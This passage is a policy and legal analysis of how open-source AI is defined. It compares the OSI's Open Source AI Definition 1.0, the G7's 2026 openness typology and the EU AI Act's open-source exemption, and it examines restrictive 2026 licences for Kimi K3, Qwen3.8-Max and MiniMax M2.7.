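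## From the Open Source AI Definition to the G7 typology

Indexes of openness produce a score, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open-source software licences, wanted a yes-or-no answer. Anyone who gets software under an approved licence knows that they can use it, change it and pass it on without asking. At a panel reported by LWN, a Linux news site, an audience member said that some companies call their licences open source but cap the number of users or the revenue a user may earn, and "we have to evaluate every single one of them". Chestek, one of the panellists, replied that such licences defeat the purpose of the initiative's standard, which was to make adoption frictionless.

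OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* warned that blurring this yes-or-no answer for AI would disrupt open innovation. Legislators had a more practical reason to want a clear line, since governments were writing special provisions for open source into their AI laws. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) said that European lawmakers struggled to define what they were exempting.

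### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative's software standard requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. When the initiative began work on AI in 2022, nobody had a clear answer to what that form was for a trained model, so it brought in more than 100 people from 27 countries to find one. According to the initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, working groups examined four AI systems and voted on which components a user would need.

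The organisers marked a component as required if it got more than twice the average number of votes per component, and as likely required if it got between 1.5 times and twice the average. This is an odd rule, because a component could do well only if others did badly. Suppose ten components shared 100 votes. The average would be 10, so a required component would need more than 20 votes, and at most four could get that many. If every member had voted for every component, each would have scored exactly the average and none would have qualified. The organisers could learn from the vote which components members thought more important, but not how many of them a user needs. The vote was only a first step, and the groups went on to write recommendations while the initiative published a series of drafts.

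The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply three things:

- **Parameters**, meaning the weights and other settings, on terms that the initiative approves.
- **Code**, meaning everything used to process the data and to train and run the system, under an approved licence.
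- **Data information**, meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The same conditions apply to a whole system, a model or a set of weights. A developer that publishes only its weights, even under an open-source licence, has not released "Open Source weights" in the initiative's sense. For this reason, OpenAI's gpt-oss models would not qualify, despite their Apache 2.0 licence.

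Data information must include a complete description of all the training data, covering where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list all training data that is available publicly or from a third party, even for a fee, and where to get it. The definition does not require the developer to publish the data itself.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* are stricter. They divide training data into four classes:

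- Data that anyone may copy and reshare, which the developer must share.
- Public data that others can inspect while it remains online, for which the developer must give the location.
- Data that others can obtain, possibly by paying, for which the developer must also give the source.
- Data that the developer cannot share, such as personal information, which it must describe in detail.

The definition does not include the duty to share data in the first class. Hinds, who spoke for the initiative in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), also counted the data as part of what a user needs, unless there was a legal obstacle. A developer that could publish its data but chose not to might therefore satisfy the wording of version 1.0 but not the initiative's explanation of it.

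Volunteers tested models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

The initiative does not treat these results as certifications, and it will not review other models. It approves legal documents and leaves the rest to users, as it does with software. That usually works for software, since anyone can see whether the source code is there. But users can't tell from a model's licence whether its data is described well enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent. Two competent reviewers could disagree about that, and nobody is responsible for settling the disagreement. A company that wants to rely on the label may therefore have to do the checking itself,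 which weakens the promise the initiative was trying to carry over from software.

### The complaint that it lets secret data through

Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* describes a consensus that the key elements of an AI system are its training data, code and parameters. The dispute was over what a developer could hold back.

Three days after the definition was published, Kühn (2024) objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public could not reproduce a system that met it. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends software users' rights, he blamed the initiative's early decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. In his view, this led the initiative to fit the definition to what companies were already doing. He wanted it to withdraw the document and reissue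 it as "recommendations". He argued that people had used and discussed free software for decades before anyone wrote the software definition, whereas in 2024 there were few generative systems to learn from. He also asked where the novelists, painters and musicians whose work is in the training data had been during the drafting.

Other critics held that training data is a model's source code. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, concluded from this that the definition "makes no sense", and suspected that companies wanting both secrecy and the "open source" label had co-opted the initiative. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition, proposed applying it unchanged to the data and the software around the model. FOSS Force, a free software news site, found his proposal too general to be much use because it ignores the problems with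 sharing data.

The initiative replies that people write source code, whereas a model acquires its behaviour in training, often in ways its developers can't predict or explain. It also gives several legal reasons for the exception:

- Patients may agree to the use of their records for training but not to publication.
- European copyright law permits some training on protected works without permitting anyone to redistribute them.
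- A work can be in the public domain in one country and protected in another. Italy, for instance, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*.

The Open Source Initiative argues that limiting open-source developers to data they could republish would confine them to a tiny niche while their closed competitors trained on everything else. It accepts that its definition doesn't guarantee reproducibility. The definition is meant to let others build on the work. For example, a hospital could use the description of the training data to assemble a matching dataset from its own patients' records.

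These are good reasons for allowing developers to train on data they can't publish, but they don't settle what to call the result. In the medical example, the Free Software Foundation would call such an application "nonfree" but accept that using it "could be ethically excusable" (quoted in OSPO Alliance, 2025). On that view, a hospital would lose only the label. The initiative's position is strongest where the label carries legal or commercial benefits, because losing the label would then mean losing those benefits too.

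The test results count against the suspicion that industry captured the process. Meta and Microsoft employees took part in a personal capacity, but Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 both failed. Kühn thought public, freely licensed training data was the ideal, but he did not yet know whether anything less would violate users' rights. He expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

### The complaint that it is too strict

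Companies that publish weights had the opposite objection. Meta had been calling its Llama models open source, and after the definition appeared a spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition". According to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), Meta argued that older definitions don't cover the complexity of current models. The OSPO Alliance's slides set out a more specific complaint, that people had made thousands of new models from Llama without its training code, so that code could hardly be necessary for modification. The slides also objected that none of the leading commercial releases met the definition.

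The software company Red Hat proposed a lower threshold in *Open source AI*, which would accept weights under an open-source licence together with open-source software components. Chris Wright, its chief technology officer, reasoned that most people who improve a model adjust its weights without using the original training data. He also argued that the link between any one training document and the finished weights is too tenuous for the data to serve as source code. Red Hat presented this threshold as a practical minimum, not a formal definition, and encouraged developers to disclose more.

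The initiative says its software definition never required developers to publish their compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, because compilers are standardised and anyone can get one. It argues that training code is not standardised, so someone without the original may be unable to repeat the developer's method.

The Llama example shows that people can do a lot with weights alone, but it shows less about the freedom to study a model, since fine-tuning Llama doesn't tell anyone what Meta trained it on. That information is of little use to someone adapting a model for customer service, but essential to someone who suspects that the training data contained poisoned examples. The title of Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) calls the definition a "take it or leave it approach", in contrast to the three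 classes of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. Both groups of critics were arguing over where to draw a single line, and moving it to satisfy one group would have made the other's complaint worse.

### A "binary gate" in 2025

Ten months after version 1.0, the initiative's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, defended the use of a single dividing line at a conference in Amsterdam. He called open source a "binary gate", though some people describe openness as a spectrum. The operating systems Linux and BSD have quite different licences, but both are open source because they meet the minimum requirements.

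The initiative was encouraged that IBM's Granite and DeepSeek R1 had come with more of their training code or infrastructure than earlier models, and that EleutherAI had published a large open dataset, the Common Pile. But many people still used "open source AI" for models that offered only downloadable weights. The initiative chose to work next on data governance, meaning standards and legal arrangements for sharing data, and organised an online conference on the subject that October. It also asked for examples from fields such as biotechnology and computer vision, and said it would develop the definition as practice matured.

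A year after the definition was published, critics Perens and Amanda Brock still rejected it, according to FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), while the initiative maintained that version 1.0 was a starting point. Maffulli left in October 2025. When Duane O'Brien became executive director in April 2026, FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) described a community still concerned about the definition. Within weeks, the initiative presented ministers with a different kind of scheme.

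### The G7's four categories

On 29 May 2026 in Paris, the G7's digital and technology ministers adopted a non-binding "Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language". According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff helped to draft the document over three months and took part in the negotiations.

The G7 text sets out four principles: communities of developers and users shape what openness means; openness is a spectrum; openness depends on use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data; and anyone who calls an AI "open" should at least state which components are available and whether restrictions apply.

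The ministers then define four categories, from most to least open. All four require the developer to release the AI free of charge.

| Category | Licence | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Yes | Yes | All of it |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Yes | Yes | All of it, or a description of any data that is legally or technically impossible to share |
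| Open Weights AI | Open source | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by purpose, country or commercial status | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

Deployment code is the code someone needs to run the model or make it work with standard software. The ministers' definition of an open-source licence allows no restrictions. Taken literally, it would exclude the GNU General Public License, which requires people who distribute a modified program to keep it under the same licence. The ministers can't have meant this, because they refer readers to the initiative's and the GNU project's lists of licences.

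The "Open Source AI" category is harder to interpret. The ministers describe it as including "possibly full training data", which makes the data sound optional. In the next sentence they allow exceptions where sharing is legally or technically impossible, which implies that the developer must otherwise publish everything. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* takes the looser reading, that a release in this category may or may not include the data. The initiative, which helped write the text, takes the stricter one.

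Under the strict reading, a release moves up to "Open Source AI with Open Data" if its developer publishes all the data, and drops to "Open Weights AI" if the developer withholds data it could have shared. That leaves "Open Source AI" only for releases whose developers shared all the data they could but had to withhold some.

### What changed between the two documents

| | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | G7 Vision |
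|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass or fail | One of four categories |
| Permissions | Use, study, modify, share | Much the same, except in Weights Available AI |
| Weights, and code to run the model | Required | Required in every category |
| Code for training and processing data | Required | Required in the two "Open Source AI" categories |
| Training data | A description | In "Open Source AI", the data itself unless sharing is impossible |
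| Description of data that the developer has published | Still required | Not required |
| Test of a good description | A skilled person could build an equivalent system | No stated test |
| Price | No condition | Free of charge |
| Downloadable weights and nothing else but code to run them | Fail | Open Weights AI or Weights Available AI, depending on the licence |

The ministers kept most of the initiative's requirements for code, and their list of what a data description should contain closely follows the initiative's. But Version 1.0 requires enough detail for a skilled person to build an equivalent system, while the G7 asks only for "sufficiently detailed" information, without saying for what purpose. The glossary also puts both "must" and "should" before this list, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear whether the list is compulsory.

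The G7 typology is stricter than the Open Source AI Definition about publishing training data. Suppose a company trains a model on millions of support conversations that it wrote itself. It publishes the weights and code and describes the conversations thoroughly, but keeps them from competitors. The wording of version 1.0 of the definition allows this. Under the stricter reading of the G7 text, the model is only "Open Weights AI", because nothing prevents the company from sharing the conversations.

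"Impossible" sets a strict standard. The initiative had defended its exception partly by arguing that the law is often unclear. A developer may be confident that it can train on a dataset but unsure whether somebody abroad may receive a copy, which makes sharing the dataset risky but not impossible. The same problem arises with technical barriers, because a dataset can be too large for almost anyone to download even though its owner could pay to put it online.

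The change in the data rule also suggests why an organisation committed to a yes-or-no definition could help write a typology with several categories. With only two categories, every condition the initiative added put more useful models in the same category as secret ones, which was a reason to be lenient about data. Once models with downloadable weights had respectable names of their own, the top categories could be stricter with less harm to developers that fell short of them. For instance, Red Hat's minimum for open-source AI is close to what the G7 calls "Open Weights AI", so a developer that meets only that minimum still gets a label with "open" in it.

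The initiative hasn't exactly abandoned its yes-or-no test. The G7 typology still uses one to separate "Open Weights AI" from "Open Source AI", and it reserves the words "open source" for releases that pass, as the initiative had long wanted. But the initiative no longer holds that this is the only boundary worth an official name.

RedMonk, an analyst firm, expects the lower boundary to matter more. It found that none of the 40 non-closed models it tracks met either "Open Source AI" category, though its list excludes OLMo and Pythia as less competitive. It therefore interprets the G7 text as replacing the term "open source AI" with "open weights" in practice. It would welcome this because "open source" could then keep its clear meaning for software.

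The Open Source Initiative disagrees. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which it published in August 2026, acknowledged that open weights free users from dependence on one vendor but argued that they leave the developer's hidden choices in place for everyone downstream. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so those choices spread widely. The initiative still used its own definition as the standard, and in October it held the first *Open Source AI Salon*, where invited experts discussed the definition's effects and practical use.

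In early December 2026, the Open Source Initiative's website still listed version 1.0 of its definition, which has the looser data rule. Kühn had predicted that the initiative would find it nearly impossible to tighten the definition once people relied on it. So far, the initiative has helped tighten the rule only in a separate, non-binding document.

### What the G7 categories leave out

The categories describe what a developer has published and under which licence. None of them covers API access, hosted access, gated access or staged release. The G7 text comes closest when it calls for transparency about "access conditions", among other things, when people describe an AI as open.

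Leaving out API access is reasonable in a typology of openness, but it puts both a model with millions of paying users and one that its developer has never announced outside the scheme. Gated releases are a bigger problem, because the ministers require a release to be free of charge but don't specify for whom. Meta's LLaMA, which was free for non-commercial use and came with code to run its weights, could count as "Weights Available AI" even though Meta chose who received it. The label would have been the same before and after the leak. The typology also doesn't include dates, so it could describe the medium-sized GPT-2 of June 2019 but not OpenAI's plan to release the rest.

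The order of the categories also hides some differences in what developers publish. BLOOM and Llama 2 would both be "Weights Available AI" because of their licences, although BigScience disclosed much more than Meta. A company that publishes half its training data under an open-source licence gets the same label as one that publishes none. The ministers' rule that developers should list the available components would show these differences and may prove more useful than the four names. The list would still not cover who can get the model, how long access will last, or what safeguards the developer has put in place.

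## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The G7's categories are voluntary, so a developer that picks the wrong one breaks no law. In the European Union, a developer whose release counts as "free and open-source" is exempt from some legal duties under the AI Act of 2024. The Act doesn't define open source. The law firm Orrick's guide, *The EU AI Act* (2024), notes that this gives the European Commission, which enforces the rules for models, some flexibility in interpreting the term.

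The European Commission published its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that favour open source. Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes. Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which cover the models themselves, matter most for model releases.

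They apply to general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act also covers models that companies supply free of charge in the course of business, so giving the weights away doesn't put a company outside it.

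### Which duties the exemption removes

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, for authorities that ask for it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
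| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* gives legislators' two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and a model is already transparent if its developer has published the weights and information about its architecture and use. But a developer can publish the weights without revealing what it trained the model on or whether it respected copyright, so the two duties about copyright and training content still apply.

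The information a developer must publish to qualify for the exemption replaces only part of the documentation it is excused from. It must publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of building it into other systems, which gives a company that wants to build a product on the model much of what it needs. But the developer doesn't have to publish an equivalent of the documentation of training and test results that it would otherwise keep for the authorities. Although it must still cooperate with the Commission, it may have no such file to hand over.

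### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Suppose a company trains two models on the same 15 trillion tokens and publishes both under Apache 2.0. The first has 70 billion parameters and takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it can be exempt. The second has 400 billion parameters and takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company must meet every duty in the table for that model. Both models would get the same label under a scheme that recorded only licences and components.

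Recital 104 of the Act states that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. This follows from the purpose of the extra duties on such models, since publishing weights lets outsiders look for dangers but doesn't mean that anyone has looked, and the developer can't recall the weights if someone finds a danger.

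Some of the extra duties fit downloadable models poorly. For example, the Commission treats the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, but this hardly applies once the developer has posted them online. Misuse is also difficult to monitor after the parameters are released. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's code of practice acknowledges this problem and encourages developers of such models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on them.

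If a company changes a systemic-risk model so heavily that it legally becomes the provider of the new version, that version also counts as a systemic-risk model, even under a more permissive licence. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently large enough to make a company the new provider.

### The test step by step

A developer that wants the exemption has to pass four checks:

1. **Risk.** The model must not be one with systemic risk.
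2. **Licence.** Anyone must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If the licence withholds any one of these rights, the model fails.
3. **Payment.** The developer must not charge for any of those four things, directly or indirectly.
4. **Publication.** The developer must publish the weights and information on the architecture and on how to use the model, clearly enough for people to exercise their rights.

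Training data and training code are not on the list. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls this a minimalist definition because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to replicate the model. An exempt model could therefore fail to meet the Open Source AI Definition. A model in the G7's "Open Weights AI" category could qualify for the exemption.

Most disputes are likely to concern the licence and payment checks. The Commission's guidelines settle many common cases:

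| Clause or arrangement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial or research use only | Fails | It restricts use |
| Separate licence needed above a certain number of monthly users | Fails | It restricts use by scale |
| Duty to credit the developer | Passes | Open-source licences may require attribution |
| Duty to share modified versions under the same terms | Passes | Open-source licences may require this too |
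| Paid hosted version, with the weights free to download | Passes | Nobody has to buy the service |
| Access only through the developer's own paid website | Fails | Users can't get the model without paying |
| The same website, free but with paid advertising | Fails | Advertising counts as charging |
| Identity check before download | Passes if reasonable | It must serve safety or security and not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin |
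| Ban on specific dangerous uses | Depends | It must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |

A developer loses the exemption if its licence restricts use above a certain number of users, even though a start-up with 500 customers may be able to use the model as freely as one under Apache 2.0. Charging for use above a certain scale also fails the payment check. A revenue limit, which some developers adopted in 2026, would presumably fail for the same reasons. Requiring attribution does not affect eligibility, though it counts against a model on the Artificial Analysis index.

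A developer can sell a hosted version, even one with premium features, and keep the exemption as long as the free model works without it. If the published weights could not run without support that only the developer sells, the Commission would count the support as a charge for the model. It makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises.

If a company sells hosted access to a model for three months and then publishes the weights, it seems to need to provide the full documentation during those three months and to qualify for the exemption afterwards. The guidelines don't discuss this example, but they require the weights to be public, and a promise to publish them later doesn't meet that condition.

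The Commission also treats requiring users' personal data to download a model like charging for it, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain. Whether a model with a download form qualifies for the exemption could therefore depend on what the company does with the email addresses, which nobody can tell from the form.

The guidelines are least clear about bans on harmful uses. In one paragraph, the Commission allows no restrictions on use except requirements for attribution and sharing under similar terms. In a later one, it permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" that keep a model out of applications posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The second passage probably works as an exception to the first, so a licence like BLOOM's, which prohibits certain uses, could qualify for the exemption. But someone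 would have to decide whether each prohibition was proportionate.

### What developers gain from the label

An exempt developer saves the cost of two sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative there. The saving is small for a company that can afford to train a leading model, and the largest models don't qualify anyway. It probably matters more to a small laboratory abroad. inno3 describes the exclusion of open-source AI as "largely formal", since the copyright and data-summary duties still apply.

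The exemption affects developers partly as legislators intended. A company might drop a user threshold from its licence to qualify, which would benefit everyone who uses the model. But a company might also call a restricted model open source and hope that no one checks, so the exemption gives open-washing a legal advantage as well as a commercial one. A company could also meet every condition while keeping its data and training methods secret. In a legal paper on the Act, Iana Kazeeva criticises the exemption for open-source systems because the law doesn't define them precisely, and argues that provisions like this undermine the concept of open source.

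Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had the Act in mind when they warned against declaring a model open on the basis of a single feature such as its licence. The exemption has other conditions too, but the two hypothetical models from the discussion of indexes illustrate their objection. Model A has permissively licensed weights but no data or training code, and it can be exempt if its developer also publishes the required information on architecture and use. Model B comes with all its data and code but has a non-commercial licence, so it cannot be exempt, even though outsiders can learn far more about it than about Model A.

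The result fits the first reason for the exemption, economic growth, because companies can build products on A but not on B. It fits the second reason, transparency, much less well. The duties the exemption removes are mainly about transparency, and a non-commercial clause doesn't make a model less transparent.

### The case for a line that officials can check

A law needs a test that companies can apply before they release a model and officials can apply afterwards. A lawyer can check a licence for a user threshold in an hour, but experts could need weeks to judge whether a description of training data meets the Open Source AI Definition's standard. A composite score would require agreement on a cut-off and on the weights of its components.

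The Commission made a similar argument about another part of the Act when it explained why it uses training computation to identify general-purpose models. It wanted conditions that are "simple to check", to limit the burden on the many developers who must find out whether the law covers them. It called computation an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

This is a good argument for a clear line, but it doesn't show that the line should depend so heavily on the licence. Published test results are as easy to check for as a non-commercial clause, and they have more to do with transparency. Making them a condition of the exemption would close part of the gap in documentation without requiring anyone to calculate a score. The current test isn't entirely mechanical either, because officials have to judge whether a safety restriction is proportionate and whether an identity check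 is reasonable. The Commission accepts that it will always need to assess individual cases.

The exemption removes so few duties that a rough line between open-source and other models seems tolerable. It would be harder to defend if an open-source licence also excused developers from testing for dangerous capabilities. The Act avoids this by requiring that testing for models with systemic risk, whatever their licence, although its main threshold for systemic risk is a single number, the amount of compute used in training. The Commission can amend the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

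### The exemption in late 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the package delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, added prohibited uses and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of the exemption for models did not change. The separate exclusion for open-source systems now covers slightly less, because it never applied to prohibited uses and there are now more of them.

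The duties for models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that wrongly relied on the exemption would lack required documentation and could face such a fine.

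The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that they went to dozens of companies. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. Exempt developers do not have to do either, so a request is an obvious occasion for one to claim the exemption and explain why it qualifies. An open-source licence does not remove the copyright duties, however. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's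 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

There appears to be no published decision yet on whether a particular model qualifies for the exemption. It is also unclear which developers rely on it, because Article 53 doesn't require them to register or announce that they are using it, though the Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A test case involving an older model may take longer, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

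## Downloadable weights with revenue limits and delays: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open

A developer loses the EU's open-source exemption if its licence restricts use above a certain scale. In 2026 several developers put such a restriction on their most capable downloadable models anyway. They also sold access to these models before publishing the weights, so a model could be API-only one week and downloadable the next.

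### From a limit on users to a limit on revenue

Meta set the precedent in July 2023 with Llama 2. Its licence allowed commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. This requirement applied to only a handful of the largest technology companies. Because Meta counted users in the month before the release, a start-up could not lose its rights by growing.

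Other developers later set limits based on revenue. Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* collects licences that resemble open-source ones but don't qualify. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with an added requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The licence for Mistral's coding model Devstral 2, released that December, was much stricter. It barred anyone from using the model if their company or employer had more than $20 million in revenue in the previous month. Read literally, this applies to employees of those companies even when they use the model at home.

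### MiniMax M2.7 and commercial use

In April 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of its model M2.7 and required written permission for any commercial use, whatever the user's size. The *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (ScanCode LicenseDB, 2026) allows individuals to run the model for coding, research and experiments, and universities and non-profit organisations to use it for non-commercial research or teaching. It also requires commercial users to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" and prohibits all military use.

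MiniMax changed the terms around the time of the release. In the discussion on Hugging Face's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-M2.7*, a user linked to a less restrictive licence that had been in the files six hours earlier. MiniMax had also called the published terms a "modified MIT license". Ryan Lee, who replied for the company, agreed that this was a poor description and said he had changed it. MiniMax may have revised the clauses too, since the copy one user pasted into the discussion has four, while ScanCode LicenseDB's copy has a fifth, which lists the free uses.

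Lee gave two reasons for the restriction. Some hosting companies were serving degraded versions of MiniMax's models, for instance by compressing them too far, and customers blamed MiniMax. Some of his colleagues had also opposed publishing the weights at all, and he described the licence as the best outcome he could get. Several users replied that MiniMax could deal with bad hosts by enforcing its trademark. That seems a better remedy for the first problem, since it would stop careless hosts from using the name without affecting companies that run the model well or don't host it for others.

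The licence is also hard to apply. It defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", but its list of free personal uses includes developing applications. A freelancer who uses M2.7 at home to write an app for sale could fit either description. One user argued that even a hobbyist who used the model to fix a bug in Linux would break the licence, because companies run Linux. That reading is probably too broad, since the hobbyist isn't working for money and the licence doesn't clearly cover the model's output.

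### Kimi K3 and the hosting clause

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only on its own platform. According to the newsletter Interconnected, it published the weights on 27 July, as promised. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. The files take up 1.56 terabytes.

NVIDIA (2026) lists K3 as available on Hugging Face from 16 July under a "Modified MIT License". The date appears to be the launch date. The licence description fits Moonshot's earlier models, but Moonshot's model card for K3, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists the licence as the Kimi K3 License.

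Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the main restriction, which applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business (roughly, one that sells access to models on its servers). Such a company needs an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million in total over any 12 consecutive months. The K2 licence also set a $20 million threshold, but for monthly revenue, so K3's threshold is one-twelfth as high. K3's requirement is also stricter than K2's, which was to display a name.

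Suppose a student, a small hosting company and a large one all download the same K3 file.

| | Student | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 12 months, with affiliates | None | $5 million | $500 million |
| Non-commercial study and modification | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selling access to K3 | Allowed | Allowed | Needs an agreement with Moonshot |
| Other commercial uses | Allowed | Allowed | Needs an agreement with Moonshot |
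| Hardware to run it | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes |

The two hosts have different rights because their revenues differ, so their rights can change even if the file doesn't. If the large host bought the small one, the small host would immediately need Moonshot's permission, because the clause counts affiliates' revenue. The revenue doesn't have to come from K3, or even from hosting. A furniture chain with $30 million in sales would need an agreement if it also had a tiny hosting business. Without the hosting business, it wouldn't need one under this clause even if its sales were $30 billion.

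Interconnected calls the revenue threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A commenter on Hugging Face's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* estimated that the hardware costs around $1 million and concluded that no company below the threshold could run the model, though a company with revenue of $10 million could rent the processors. Still, the allowance for small hosts is worth less for K3 than for a model that runs on one cheap server.

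### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but kept its largest line, Qwen-Max, for its own services. In 2025 it sold access to Qwen3-Max through its cloud without publishing the weights. It also kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed in spring 2026 and released Qwen3.7-Max without weights on 20 May. Digital Applied (2026) describes the Max line as an attempt to win business customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba had planned to publish weights for a lower tier of the 3.7 generation, but none had appeared by 25 May.

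The newsletter AI Central linked the closed models to Alibaba's financial targets. The company wanted $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which required growth of more than 40% a year. It had also promised to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three years. In March, Alibaba had launched Wukong, a platform of AI agents for businesses, which was to distribute Qwen3.6-Plus to customers. If that model had been downloadable, other cloud companies could have sold it too.

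Alibaba reversed this policy within months. It launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, according to Model Production's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.8-Max*, and had posted downloadable weights by 12 August. The model card, Hugging Face's *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, calls this the first open release of a Max-class model.

The downloadable version handles only text and always reasons step by step. The hosted version, which Alibaba sells, also accepts images, can answer without that reasoning and comes with built-in tools. It accepts a million tokens of context by default, while the downloadable version is designed for 262,144 tokens and users can extend it to about a million. The benchmark table on the download page gives results for "Qwen3.8-Max", Alibaba's name for the hosted version, so some scores may not apply to the downloadable version.

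The licence also protects Alibaba's business. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that host it or build coding assistants on it must seek a separate licence if they earn more than $50 million a year. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports the same threshold but refers to an "AI work assistant", a broader term than coding assistant. This suggests Alibaba is protecting its office software as well as its cloud.

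Another model in the same generation, *Qwen/Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, has stricter terms. The Qwen Community License, which a user copied onto the model's Hugging Face page, requires hosts and makers of work assistants to get a separate licence whatever their revenue. It exempts a company's internal use if no third party gets access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. That condition is demanding for a programming model, because companies routinely ship the code it writes to customers. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, which has none of these limits, so the name "Qwen3.8" covers at least three sets of terms.

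### The retreat that commentators saw in the spring

In spring 2026, Chinese developers appeared to be giving up on open releases. BestHub described a shift towards restricting commercial use, citing MiniMax's licence, the label Moonshot required for Kimi K2.5, and Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus. AI Central noted that people on community sites were adapting older Qwen releases and that Alibaba's commercial work had "moved beyond them".

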